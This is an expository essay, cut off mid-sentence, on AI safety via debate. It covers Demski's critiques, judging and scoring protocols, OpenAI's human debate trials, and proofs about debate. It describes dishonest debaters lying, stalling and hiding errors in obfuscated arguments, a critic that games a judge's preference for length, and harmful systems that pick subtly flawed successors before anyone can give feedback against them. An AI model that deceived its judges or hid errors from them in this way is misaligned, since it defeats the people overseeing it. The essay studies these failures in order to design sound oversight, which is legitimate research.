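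Each step helps a little, and Demski wants to take all of them at once, which he calls learning at all levels. People can't give separate feedback on infinitely many levels, so lessons have to carry over between them. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is a good starting point at nearly every level.

The difficulty is clearest in a design where one part answers questions and a second part adjusts the first in response to people's criticism of its reasoning. If the second part misunderstands the criticism, it will adjust the first part badly, and people have no way to criticise the second part. A third part to supervise the second would have the same problem. Demski therefore asks for whole-process feedback, in which people can correct anything in the system that can change its behaviour, including whatever handles the corrections.

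In debate training, the debaters argue and the judge, usually a stand-in for a human, determines which arguments training will strengthen. Suppose the judge believes that a base rate from a larger group is always more reliable, and Alice, one of the debaters, objects that the clinic's figure fits the patient better. The judge evaluates her objection by the same rule she is criticising, so she loses. After enough losses, training makes her stop raising the one objection that could have exposed the flaw in the judge's rule.

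Askell's reply is that a judge who doesn't want to be biased will accept the correction. But this requires the judge to have a sound way of choosing between rules, even if the current rule is bad. If the judge chooses whichever rule uses more data, Alice will lose that argument too. Some proofs about debate protocols allow for judges who make mistakes, but they don't include a way for the debaters to retrain the judge.

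Demski hoped to avoid the regress with a single system that accepts feedback about itself. Jérémy agreed that this would stop the regress, but objected that the result would depend heavily on where the system started and that two such systems might not agree about which norms to follow. According to the review, the post also does not show that its criteria are critical for safety, so a reader could dismiss them as "nice to have".

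Demski's own proposal also had trouble at the top level. It used quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly safe options, so that they never rely completely on their scoring rule. Each generation of systems supplied the scoring rule and the options for choosing the next. Demski saw that harmful systems in the first generation could choose successors that looked innocent but contained subtle bugs. The harmful systems would then be gone before anyone gave feedback against them. The sequel, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, moves the model closer to HCH and amplification, and in it Demski says he has begun to doubt whether quantilizers are the right place to start.

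A flawed judge could have similar lasting effects. If developers train debaters under that judge and then use them to judge the next generation of debates, replacing the original judge won't remove what the debaters learned.

### Whether HCH could correct itself

The comments on *Learning Normativity* discuss whether HCH has this problem. One commenter suggested that the goal should be to design a mechanism so good that nobody could expect to find a better one, rather than to get norms exactly right. Demski agreed, and wanted a theory that would achieve this by construction, because anyone who could say what a better mechanism would do differently could tell the system, which would take it into account.

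In his view, HCH did not meet that test. If people noticed systematic flaws in how it reasons, "we would not be able to systematically correct them". For example, if the person at each node always uses the general population's base rate, every copy has the same habit, including any copy asked to check the work. HCH is defined by what this person would do, so the definition doesn't include corrections from outside. Researchers could teach the person the better rule first, but that would define a different HCH.

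Elsewhere in the comments, Demski had been more positive about amplification. He wrote that it offers a sort of "feedback at all levels". The model learns to answer all kinds of questions, which can include questions about human values, how to learn them, and how to answer questions like those. He added that this helps only to the extent that the person uses the answers.

The commenter thought that HCH might pass the test after all. For any claim, the person could ask how strongly to believe it, and the copies could work out the correct way to do Bayesian reasoning, what to assume before seeing the data, and how well the claim predicts the data. This would be very inefficient, and it would need enough thinking time at each node, a deep enough tree, and an expressive enough natural language. The commenter said they might be "confused or being sloppy".

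This reply has some merit. The researchers who notice a flaw in HCH are people, so a person inside HCH with enough time might notice it too. But copies elsewhere in the tree, such as one looking up the frequency of a disease, will use the old rule unless someone tells them about the new one. And if people would defend the flaw even after careful thought, more copies of the same person are unlikely to help.

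The part about imitation mostly doesn't apply to debate. Debaters are trained to win, so they can use arguments that no person would have thought of, and they don't have to share the judge's habits. Demski's language example even counts in debate's favour, because he observes that people are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it. In HCH a person has to do both, whereas in debate the models do most of the producing and the person has to recognise the better argument.

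The part about systematic flaws does apply, because a person, or a model of one, still decides every debate. Developers can at least intervene from outside by teaching judges or changing the rules, which HCH in its ideal form doesn't allow. The commenter's reply also applies, because debaters can argue about how to reason, as Alice did.

Demski's point about feedback at all levels is harder to apply to debate. Developers could hold debates on questions such as "When should a judge prefer the clinic's figure?" and train the model to answer them well. That wouldn't by itself change how the judge decides the next debate about a patient, or how the model argues in it. Demski found a similar gap in his own proposal. His system could learn better ways to interpret feedback, but it would still process direct human feedback in the original way. For debate, someone would have to check that the answers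 about judging were right, and developers would then have to use them to retrain the judge.

### How much feedback people can give, and how much they need to

Shah, who covered both of Demski's posts in his newsletter, doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels. When people think about method in the abstract, he wrote, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Someone who agrees that larger samples give better estimates may not think of the clinic until one of its patients comes up.

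Demski accepted that this was a significant barrier, but replied that his system only had to be able to handle feedback at every level, and that a single piece of advice often applies to many levels. For instance, advice about sensible probabilistic reasoning could help a system judge both the world and its own ways of evaluating things. Shah asked whether Demski would settle for five levels if people couldn't give feedback at the sixth. Demski said it would depend on the reason. If people couldn't keep that many levels in mind, he would want the system to reason as if people with better memories had given it feedback, provided that people would endorse their reasoning. He warned that the easiest way to extend human feedback to higher levels is to copy human ineptitude at those levels.

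Shah's doubt partly supports debate, because debate asks people to settle concrete disputes. A judge who hears about the woman at the clinic is much more likely to see why her group matters than a committee drafting rules for judges. But answering the second objection means correcting the judging standard itself, and Shah expects people to do badly at that level.

Shah also thought a way of interpreting feedback might be good enough without being perfect. If a system had learned an adequate notion of being helpful, he wrote, "it seems like we're probably fine". Demski objected to the habit of arguing that things are "probably fine" and wanted an actual estimate of the probability. Shah replied that it had been an offhand remark in a newsletter and that he hoped to do better in reality.

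Shah's more substantial argument was that a model can have different standards from the method that trained it. OpenAI trained models to summarise text using the standard formula for preference learning, which is a crude theory of how people choose. Shah thought the same method could train GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to interpret people's instructions sensibly in context, which is a much more careful way of understanding people than the formula. By the same argument, a model trained through debate could come to reason better than its judge. Its training data includes textbooks on probability, and practice at arguing might lead it to use what they contain.

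This seems most plausible where the judge has no firm view. But where the judge is regularly wrong, every verdict pushes the model away from the textbook. A commenter on Demski's post about complete feedback described a related danger. If people edit a system in a way that increases the loss it is continually trained to reduce, training may bypass the edit. Developers would face this danger if they taught a debater the clinic rule while its judge still rewarded 9%. Even if the model retained the rule, it might answer 9% when working alone, particularly if developers keep only the first debater's answer after training, as Google DeepMind has chosen to do.

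Shah raised another problem for systems that learn to interpret feedback. If the order of the feedback matters, early mistakes can make the system keep misinterpreting later feedback, but if the order doesn't matter, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback as it goes along. Demski proposed keeping all the feedback in one pool and restarting training whenever more arrives. The system would first interpret the whole pool naively, then use what it learned to reinterpret it, repeating this until the interpretation stopped improving or it seemed unsafe to continue. He conceded that restarting after every piece of feedback would be impractical. Shah still suspected that a bad first interpretation could spoil the later ones, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

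Debate suits this remedy in one way, because developers can store the transcripts and have better judges decide them again. But debaters trained under the old judge will have stopped making arguments that the old judge rejected. If Alice gave up on the clinic's figure long ago, it won't appear in the recent transcripts, and the new judge may have nothing to choose between. The developers would have to run new debates and get the debaters to try the argument again.

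Shah wanted researchers to be able to notice when a method failed, fix it and carry on. He didn't think it had to work for systems of unlimited ability. On that view, the second objection is less serious, because the correction can come from outside the game. But someone still has to notice the failure, and a regular error by the judge would be easy to miss because both debaters would answer 9%, the verdicts would be consistent, and the stand-in would predict them well. To find the mistake, someone would have to follow up the clinic's patients and count how many of those who tested positive had the condition.

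## The case that it depends on how debates are judged and scored

In both objections, the verdict rewards whatever persuades the judge. But the rules could require the judge to punish the first lie, or to settle a single disputed point and ignore everything else. Debaters trained under those rules would learn to argue differently. So perhaps we can only answer whether debate teaches better standards of reasoning for a specific protocol, meaning the rules for who speaks when, what debaters may challenge, how the judge decides and how points are scored.

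Much of the case for this view comes from Demski, who in July 2020 asked other researchers how a judge should decide a debate. He was willing to grant that pointing out a flaw is easier than making a misleading argument, but he still didn't see why debate would work with a human judge. Irving and colleagues suggested picking whoever said the most useful true thing, but this doesn't explain how the judge should tell who did. Demski wanted a judging strategy that made truthful play the equilibrium and rewarded debaters for progress toward it. He also wanted an ordinary person to be able to use it, whether the debaters were good or bad.

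### Adding up a list of numbers

Demski tested judging rules on a toy problem. Suppose people can add two numbers but no more, and they want an AI system to add long lists. Take the list 12, 7, 20, 11, 9, 15, 4, 13, which adds up to 91. Alice says the total is 92, because the first four numbers make 50 and the last four make 42. The judge can check that 50 + 42 = 92 but can't check either half. Bob challenges the 42. Alice splits it into 24 for the 9 and 15, and 18 for the 4 and 13. Bob challenges the 18, and the judge adds 4 and 13 and gets 17.

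The judge has caught the error with three additions. For a list of 1,024 numbers, ten would be enough. But this works only if Alice agrees to split up her total and loses the debate if she gives a false subtotal. Demski went through the obvious judging rules and found that none of them reliably ensured both.

The most natural rule is to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be correct. Demski considered this the ideal but thought it would train debaters badly. Early in training, both debaters make a lot of mistakes. When Bob exposes the false 18, the judge learns that Alice got a subtotal wrong, but Bob's own total may be 140. A judge voting on the totals could still reasonably prefer Alice's. The vote then neither rewards Bob for finding the error nor penalizes Alice for making it. In general, this rule rewards a debater for arguing slightly better only if the improvement changes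 the judge's vote.

The trouble late in training is that the judge has learned whom to trust. If Alice answers first, she can choose the correct total, and Bob, who has to say something different, is left with a wrong one. Suppose first answers are now correct 95% of the time. Bob objects whether Alice is right or wrong, so the fact that he objects tells the judge nothing:

P(Alice is right | Bob objects) = (0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.95

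The judge votes for Alice whether or not she splits her total into subtotals. She could stop giving reasons or get a little careless and still win most of the time, so nothing keeps her playing honestly once training has taught her to. A judge who trusts neither debater is no better off, because most of the transcript is then subtotals that the judge can't check.

This problem comes partly from requiring Bob to disagree, and people who replied to Demski suggested ways around it. Both debaters could answer at once, but because they are copies of one network, they may often give the same answer, which produces no training signal. Paul Christiano suggested discarding those cases and sampling again. The organisers could also hide the order of the answers from the judge, or assign each debater a side of a yes-or-no question. Demski thought assigning sides basically dealt with his concern, but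 he worried that many worthwhile questions have no clean yes-or-no answer.

Under a different rule, every statement counts as true until someone refutes it, and every refutation counts as sound until someone refutes that. Demski associated this rule with high-school debating and called it terrible, because it rewards whoever speaks last. For example, Alice can use the last turn to deny Bob's 41, and he has no turn left to defend it.

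Demski had more hope for a rule under which the first debater to state a falsehood loses. He took it from the holiday example, where a debater who abandons Alaska for Hawaii has admitted defeat. A falsehood is anything the judge believes to be wrong, perhaps with the help of the opponent's arguments. If neither debater states one, the judge votes for the more likely answer. At first he expected the rule to teach debaters to stay honest for longer and longer.

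He then imagined such a debate. One system says the total is 92 and offers no support. The other says 91 and gives the two halves, 50 and 41. The first system calls this a lie but refuses to say which half is wrong. The judge can't add up the list, so neither total counts as a proven falsehood, and the judge falls back on trusting the system that is usually right. The second system has gained nothing by explaining itself and has made more statements that could turn out to be false. The safest strategy under this rule is to state a conclusion without support, which teaches a system little about inference.

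### Christiano's depth rule

Christiano replied with a rule that limits the number of rounds and makes the judge's trust depend on how many remain. If no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge decides assuming that each debater could have defended each statement in a debate of N rounds. If somebody challenges a statement, the next debate is about that statement alone, lasts N rounds, and decides the whole game.

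This removes the advantage of giving no justification. If one system says 92 without support and the other says 91 because the two halves sum to 50 and 41, the judge provisionally accepts those sums, and 91 wins. The first system can avoid losing only by challenging one of the sums, which narrows the argument from eight numbers to four. Christiano said that a debater who justifies an answer will beat one who neither justifies their own nor challenges the justification.

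The rule doesn't require the judge to accept every unchallenged claim. In the last round, "X because of Y and Z" should carry no weight unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are evident to the judge. Christiano used this to answer Demski's worry about circular arguments. A debater might derive each of two long, false equations from the other. If the circle is longer than the debate, the opponent can't show all of it. But the judge will still be unsure about whichever equation is under discussion in the final round, and that doubt should carry back to the original answer.

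Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption is false at the start of training, when debaters can defend very little. Even at the end of training, an unchallenged statement shows only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging it. Two conflicting answers may also both be defensible in a debate of N rounds. Christiano described what a judge can infer in that case as basically the open research question, and he hoped the inferences would get stronger as N grew. He also didn't know how much anyone could justify in N rounds. He doubted that debate research most needed a more precise rule, since judges in practice did well enough with rough instructions.

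Demski had trouble seeing the full rule until Christiano pointed him to a written version, and he said afterwards that he was still confused about some of it. One of his complaints was that debaters know how long the debate will last. In the last round, a debater can say something indefensible because nobody can reply, and in the round before, something that takes two replies to refute. Demski would rather have the debate end at random, so that every statement faces the same expected scrutiny, and he built this into his own scoring scheme.

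### Scoring each argument as it comes

Christiano's rule suits problems like the list, which break into parts that a person can check. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard questions generally break down this way. Demski was sceptical of it, and in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* he looked for a reason to believe in debate that didn't depend on it.

Demski started from the researcher Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would violate people's values, there is a way to explain to them why. He extended this to arguments, conjecturing that if an argument is bad, another argument, which he calls a defeater, can show the judge what is wrong with it. A defeater may itself be bad, in which case it has a defeater too. Demski admitted that the conjecture isn't clearly true, but he found it hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way nobody could ever explain.

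In his version of debate, one side makes a proposal and the two sides take turns. After each turn, the debate stops with a fixed probability. The judge considers each new argument on its merits, as if no one were going to defeat it. A debater who convincingly defeats the previous argument gets 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gets nothing. The judge never has to assume that one of the debaters is honest or to accept claims that nobody has checked.

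In Demski's example, a person has found $100. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work until the money runs out. This convinces the judge, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that everyone at work is too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, so the second system loses 2 points and the first gains 1. The second system concedes, and both finish on −1. If the first proposal had been sound from the start, the second system should have conceded at once, and both would have finished on zero.

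The penalty is 2 points because a smaller one would make lying worthwhile. Suppose Bob has run out of honest things to say. He can concede for zero points or offer a false rebuttal that the judge will believe for now. The debate stops after his turn with probability *p*. If it continues, Alice refutes him. When a defeat costs 1 point, his false rebuttal is worth on average

1 − (1 − p) = p

and when it costs 2 points, it is worth

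1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

With p = 0.1, Bob expects to gain 0.1 points by lying under the first rule and to lose 0.8 under the second. He should always lie under the first rule, since he might get the last word and loses nothing if he doesn't. Under the second, he should concede unless the debate is at least as likely to stop as to continue.

This assumes that Alice always refutes him. If she manages it only with probability *q*, his lie is worth 1 − 2(1 − p)q, which is positive whenever q is below about 0.56 (still with p = 0.1). The same formula applies to an honest debater who wants to expose a lie but may meet a convincing false reply. If that happens 70% of the time, exposing the lie is worth

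1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.26

so the honest debater does better to keep quiet. With a 1-point penalty, speaking up would have been worth 0.37. The larger penalty discourages true objections along with false ones, and which effect matters more depends on how well the judge can tell them apart.

Vojtěch Kovařík had warned about something like this in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should speak if a confused judge declares a draw, but may do better to say nothing if a confused judge makes both debaters lose. Kovařík concluded that rewards must stay fully adversarial, because otherwise debaters can gain by going easy on each other.

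Demski accepted that this criticism applies to his game whenever the debaters aren't already honest. If a convincing false defeater always exists, each debater can keep gaining 1 point while the other loses 2. This resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both may prefer to resign early, which also leaves less material to train on. But he saw a practical advantage in his scoring if developers found a way to detect lying inside the network. They could simply penalise it, because he wants both debaters to be honest. In the usual zero-sum game with free answers, that penalty would spoil the game, because the second debater is supposed to look for a plausible lie when the first has told the truth.

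Barnes also argued that if the judge can't trust claims further down in an argument, debate may only eliminate bad answers, and developers might have to run an enormous number of debates to find a good answer. Demski replied that he was thinking of answers with short explanations, such as a delivery route, which is hard to find but easy to check. For these, debaters need to learn only a modest kind of honesty, making statements that the judge would still believe after any single honest reply. He expected this to be easier to learn than honesty that has to withstand a long debate, because one reply can expose each lie. Once debaters had learned it, developers could freeze them and let the judge consult them on harder questions.

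### What Demski and Shah conceded

Shah doubted that the new scoring solved anything. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he pointed out that ordinary zero-sum scoring already favours honesty if liars eventually run out of replies. In the list example, there is nothing convincing left to say once the judge has added 4 and 13. A losing debater may keep arguing, but that does little harm, because developers can use the answer of the debater who spoke first. Demski objected that if the losing side always has another convincing reply, the result depends on who gets the last word. Honesty might still be an equilibrium, but a weak one, since a debater with no honest reply left would lose nothing by lying.

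Shah replied that no scoring rule would help if every argument, including every honest one, had a rebuttal that convinced the judge. The points depend only on how the judge reacts, and the judge would react to honest and dishonest arguments in the same way. For any honest strategy, there would be a sometimes dishonest one that scores just as well, so honesty couldn't be the only equilibrium. Under the +1/−2 rule, he expected the first debater to say whatever it liked and the second to concede, since even a true objection would draw a convincing false reply.

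Demski agreed. He had assumed only that false replies to honest arguments would be harder to find, not that none existed. A perfect player would find them anyway, so the difference disappears at equilibrium, and any case for his scheme has to be about training. His best argument was that a model that already argues honestly might stay honest because its first clumsy lies would lose. To win by lying, it would have to learn to lie well in a single training step. He admitted that this would be difficult to establish, that the +1/−2 rule would help only in rather odd circumstances, and that spelling all this out had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate.

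Shah had argued that Demski's assumption about defeaters reintroduced a weak form of factored cognition, in which every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a person could verify, even if no person could find the tree. Demski offered a counterexample. If Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, "fish" is the correct answer to a question about that lunch, but no argument of any length could establish it today. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been using "correct" for answers whose supporting arguments eventually have no defeaters. He also accepted that if defeaters of good arguments are harder to find than defeaters of bad ones, debate might well lead to honest behaviour in practice.

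The exchange shows that only so much can depend on the protocol. When a judge can sometimes recognise a bad argument, scoring determines how much a debater risks by making one. But if the judge reacts to Bob's general-population figure the same way whether or not it fits the patient, changing the number of points won't teach Bob to choose better figures.

### What happened when people debated

Demski and Shah were reasoning about players who find nearly every good move. *Writeup*, an early 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what people did in the trials at OpenAI. In one free-text debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater understood the question but stalled by asking what "varying" density meant, then added another question.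 This left the judge with two open questions and no easy way to see who was avoiding an answer. In many debates, both people ended up repeating the most compelling parts of their own cases.

The dishonest debater could also control how the argument was framed by choosing how to break the problem down. Each claim might be true on its own, but a misleading breakdown could still lead to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this framing than when they could present their own case.

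Limiting each round to one disputed claim made evasion harder. To stop one side from controlling the narrative, the team had both debaters build their cases simultaneously, in two to four claims and within 250 characters. The debaters then objected to each other's arguments. A debater could concede an objection, which added it to their own argument, or challenge it. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. Later rules also let debaters dispute whether a set of claims supported the answer, so that an honest debater could attack a misleading argument made up of true statements.

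Barnes and colleagues also told the judge to assume that one debater was completely honest. The judge could then look for signs of lying or evasion, which is often much easier than weighing both cases in full. The assumption doesn't have to be true. If complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time under this rule, the best strategy is to be honest.

The team told judges that a conceded objection was probably valid, but thought this inference was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of winning, even a poor one. The honest debater, who is well ahead, may then concede a bad objection because arguing about it is riskier than letting it stand.

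They also worried that their rule would reward complete honesty but not small improvements. Demski later found the same weakness in judges who vote for the likelier answer. A commenter suggested that punishing lies might supply the missing reward. Suppose the debaters take turns, the judge catches every lie, and the first to lie loses. If Alice lies in 30% of her statements and Bob in 20% of his, Alice loses about 68% of the debates in which she goes first and 55% of those in which Bob does. Bob wins more often because he lies less, even though he isn't fully honest. The commenter added that this depends on how much judges reward correct objections on points that don't matter to the question, since a cornered debater will start to argue that the point is irrelevant.

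The team kept revising the rules, so the trials did not test how well the final version would hold up against debaters trained on it. The team had also encountered long arguments with a flaw that neither debater could find, and the new format did not fix this problem.

### The habits that each rule rewards

A judge who votes for the answer that seems more likely rewards debaters for guessing which conclusion the judge will end up believing. This may lead to good reasoning when the judge is open-minded and can follow the evidence, but otherwise it encourages debaters to agree with what the judge already thinks. If the judge accepts any claim that goes unrefuted, debaters learn to always have another reply ready, whatever its quality. If the judge punishes the first false claim, debaters learn not to assert more than they can support, but they also learn to withhold their reasons.

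Christiano's rule rewards breaking a conclusion into steps and looking for the weakest step in someone else's argument. This may be the most useful of these habits for a model working alone, because the model can break up its own answers the same way before giving them. The rule helps much less with knowledge that doesn't come in steps, such as a physicist's sense, after hundreds of problems, that a certain approach will go wrong. Cross-examination also gives debaters a reason to use words consistently.

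Demski's scoring rewards a debater for conceding when the other side is right. Zero-sum debate discourages this, because a debater who has lost the argument gains nothing by admitting it. In a more recent protocol, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic reads a proposed answer and decides whether to agree with it. Whether the critic learns to agree for good reasons still depends on the reward. Demski's rule, for example, gives the same score to a debater who concedes because the opponent is right and one who concedes to avoid losing to a clever false reply.

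Scoring can also affect how confident debaters are. Barnes and Christiano noticed that simply counting wins encourages overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the other says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave more probability to what turned out to be the case, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore switched to a scoring rule that looks at the stated probabilities themselves. With a logarithmic score, where each debater receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome, the averages are

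honest: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10

overconfident: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.18

and the honest debater comes out ahead. This is about as direct a way as there is to build a reasoning standard into a game, because a debater gets the best average score by stating its real degree of belief. It needs somebody to establish what was true, however, and in most debates that is again the judge.

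*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule against a different fault, relying on arguments that small errors can overturn. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the sound papers in a field support it, and she counts 50 out of 99. If she is wrong about even one of the 50, she no longer has a majority. Under the rule, Bob wins if he can show that her argument is this sensitive to small errors. Debaters then have a reason to prefer arguments that survive a few mistakes, which is sensible when the evidence depends on human judgement. The drawback is that an honest debater also loses if the true count is 50 out of 99 and no less sensitive argument is available.

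Debate rules can reward habits that nobody intended. In preliminary runs for the DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it came to win almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers acknowledge that they also kept the critic from making its points with enough nuance. That is a loss for reasoning, because explaining why an argument is misleading often takes more words than the argument itself.

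## What the proofs about debate protocols assume of the judge

Demski, Shah and Christiano tested debate rules on small examples and often disagreed about what trained debaters would do. Other researchers have tried to prove that, under a particular protocol, debaters who play well end up giving correct answers. Since 2018, the assumptions these proofs make about debaters have become much more realistic. The earliest proofs assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, while recent ones cover debaters who can't solve every problem. The assumptions about the judge have changed much less. Most of the proofs assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly, and show how debate can extend those answers to questions far too big for the judge to answer alone. A few allow the judge to make mistakes, but only of certain kinds.

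### The PSPACE theorem

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat the problems such algorithms can solve as roughly those that computers can solve in practice. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

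In their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater supplies evidence, it can also check answers it couldn't have found, such as a completed sudoku. If a second debater argues against the first, it can decide whether the first has an opening statement that survives every reply the second could make. Each further turn lets the judge decide harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE (the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), someone can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal debate before that judge gives the correct answer.

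Their example is counting the primes up to a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, this takes about 100 rounds. The judge does some subtraction and tests one number for primality, whereas a direct count would require testing 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

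In this theorem, the judge is chosen to suit the problem, so a judge of prime-counting debates can always tell whether a number is prime. The paper describes its judges as "limited but free of error". If the judge's test instead wrongly accepted 91 (7 × 13), Alice could lose by giving the true count. Bob could keep objecting to whichever half contains 91 until only 91 was left, and the judge would side with him. Alice would therefore do better to include 91 in her total. The debate would still work as designed, but it would count the numbers that pass the judge's test instead of the primes.

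*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge looks only there. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The paper also proves that any problem debate can decide efficiently needs only a logarithmic amount of reading. This would save a great deal of human time, but the whole verdict depends on one check, and the proofs assume a judge who makes no errors. If the judge misunderstood one type of step, a dishonest debater would need to find only one step of that type among the million.

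### A perfect reasoner with limited patience

A judge can reason flawlessly and still reach the wrong answer if there is too much evidence to hear. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled such a judge mathematically. In the model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer between 0 and 1, and they take turns revealing true features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with the right probabilities for all the possible worlds and updates them correctly. Each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final estimate, and gains points for the opponent's distance. A debate is truth-promoting if every answer that can win under optimal play is true.

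Suppose a lamp has three switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and is lit if an odd number of them are on. A judge who has seen only two switches must put the chance that the lamp is lit at 50%. If each debater can reveal one switch, both do best to answer 50%, although the lamp is certainly either on or off. Two turns each aren't enough either, because a debater who has answered 50% can use its turns to reveal irrelevant features. With three turns each, a debater who gives the true answer can reveal all three switches and win. Kovařík and Carey count such stalling among the incentives that their simple model shares with practical debates.

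The judge in this model has a perfect standard of reasoning, so debate can improve only the evidence. In the lamp example, a judge who says 50% after seeing two switches has reasoned correctly. If developers treated every wrong verdict as a fault in the judge's standard and tried to correct it through training, they could make a good standard worse.

### Obfuscated arguments

Both models assume debaters who know everything relevant. Real debaters have limited computing power, which leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments that Barnes and her colleagues encountered in their trials at OpenAI. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with an error that neither debater can locate, even if both know it is there.

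For example, Alice might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She could divide the possible factors into 100 ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both know that at least one of her 100 claims is false. But to say which, her opponent, Bob, would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption depends on that being very hard.

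Now suppose that an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob challenges a step at random, and the judge, who never errs about a single step, checks it. Bob catches the error 1% of the time, so Alice wins 99% of these debates with a false conclusion. If each step rests on another 100 steps with one hidden error, his chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The check also tells the judge very little. A judge who began by thinking there was a 50% chance of a hidden error should conclude, after one random step turns out to be sound, that

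P(hidden error | step is sound) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497

The judge could refuse to believe any argument this long, but then honest 100-step arguments would lose as well.

Although the judge's standard for individual steps is sound here, the verdicts would still train debaters to make long arguments whose errors are hard to find, which is a bad standard for whole arguments.

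### Writing the argument out in full

One solution is to make Alice write out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob can then read all of it and point to the faulty step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this approach. In its protocol, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

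The proof represents human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory means a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. In a more realistic version, it gives each answer with some probability, as a randomly chosen person would.

The paper's example of the second version is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws in their methods, and analyse the rest. When Alice discards a study, she must also estimate how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed. If she estimates 75% and Bob challenges the estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

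So Alice has to predict the raters' answers. Suppose one step in the argument about the clinic patient is "the general population's rate applies to her", and 80% of raters would agree. The correct estimate under this protocol is 80%. If Alice says 10% because she knows the clinic's rate is the right one, Bob can challenge her and win.

This version also requires that the final result not be too sensitive to the human answers. If the chance of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of the final result may shift by no more than a fixed number K of points. The judge's workload doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K and is large even when K = 1. Alice's estimate then has to be accurate to about a sixth of a percentage point, and the formula in the proof requires roughly 20 million human answers to the disputed question.

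Within these limits, the theorem covers any problem whose solution people could verify by reflecting on it at great length, so it extends human standards to questions nobody has time to work through. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

According to Li and colleagues, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single system can use human time this efficiently without an opponent for some computations, including those whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers is corrupted. An opponent still matters to Shah's claim because it can raise a better rule that nobody asked about, but the efficiency theorems don't measure that benefit.

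### Prover-estimator debate and stability

Writing everything out gives up much of what made debate attractive, since a short debate was supposed to stand in for an enormous argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep debates short without rewarding hidden errors. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the subclaims and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. A human judgement decides the last round.

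In each round, Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she correctly predicts its direction, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. In the earlier rounds, Bob makes an error if his new probabilities don't fit the one he gave before. In the last round, he makes an error if his probability doesn't match the human judgement.

Suppose Alice offers the 100-step argument with one hidden error. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so he gives every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, she gains 0.01. If it is the false one, she loses 0.99. On average she gains

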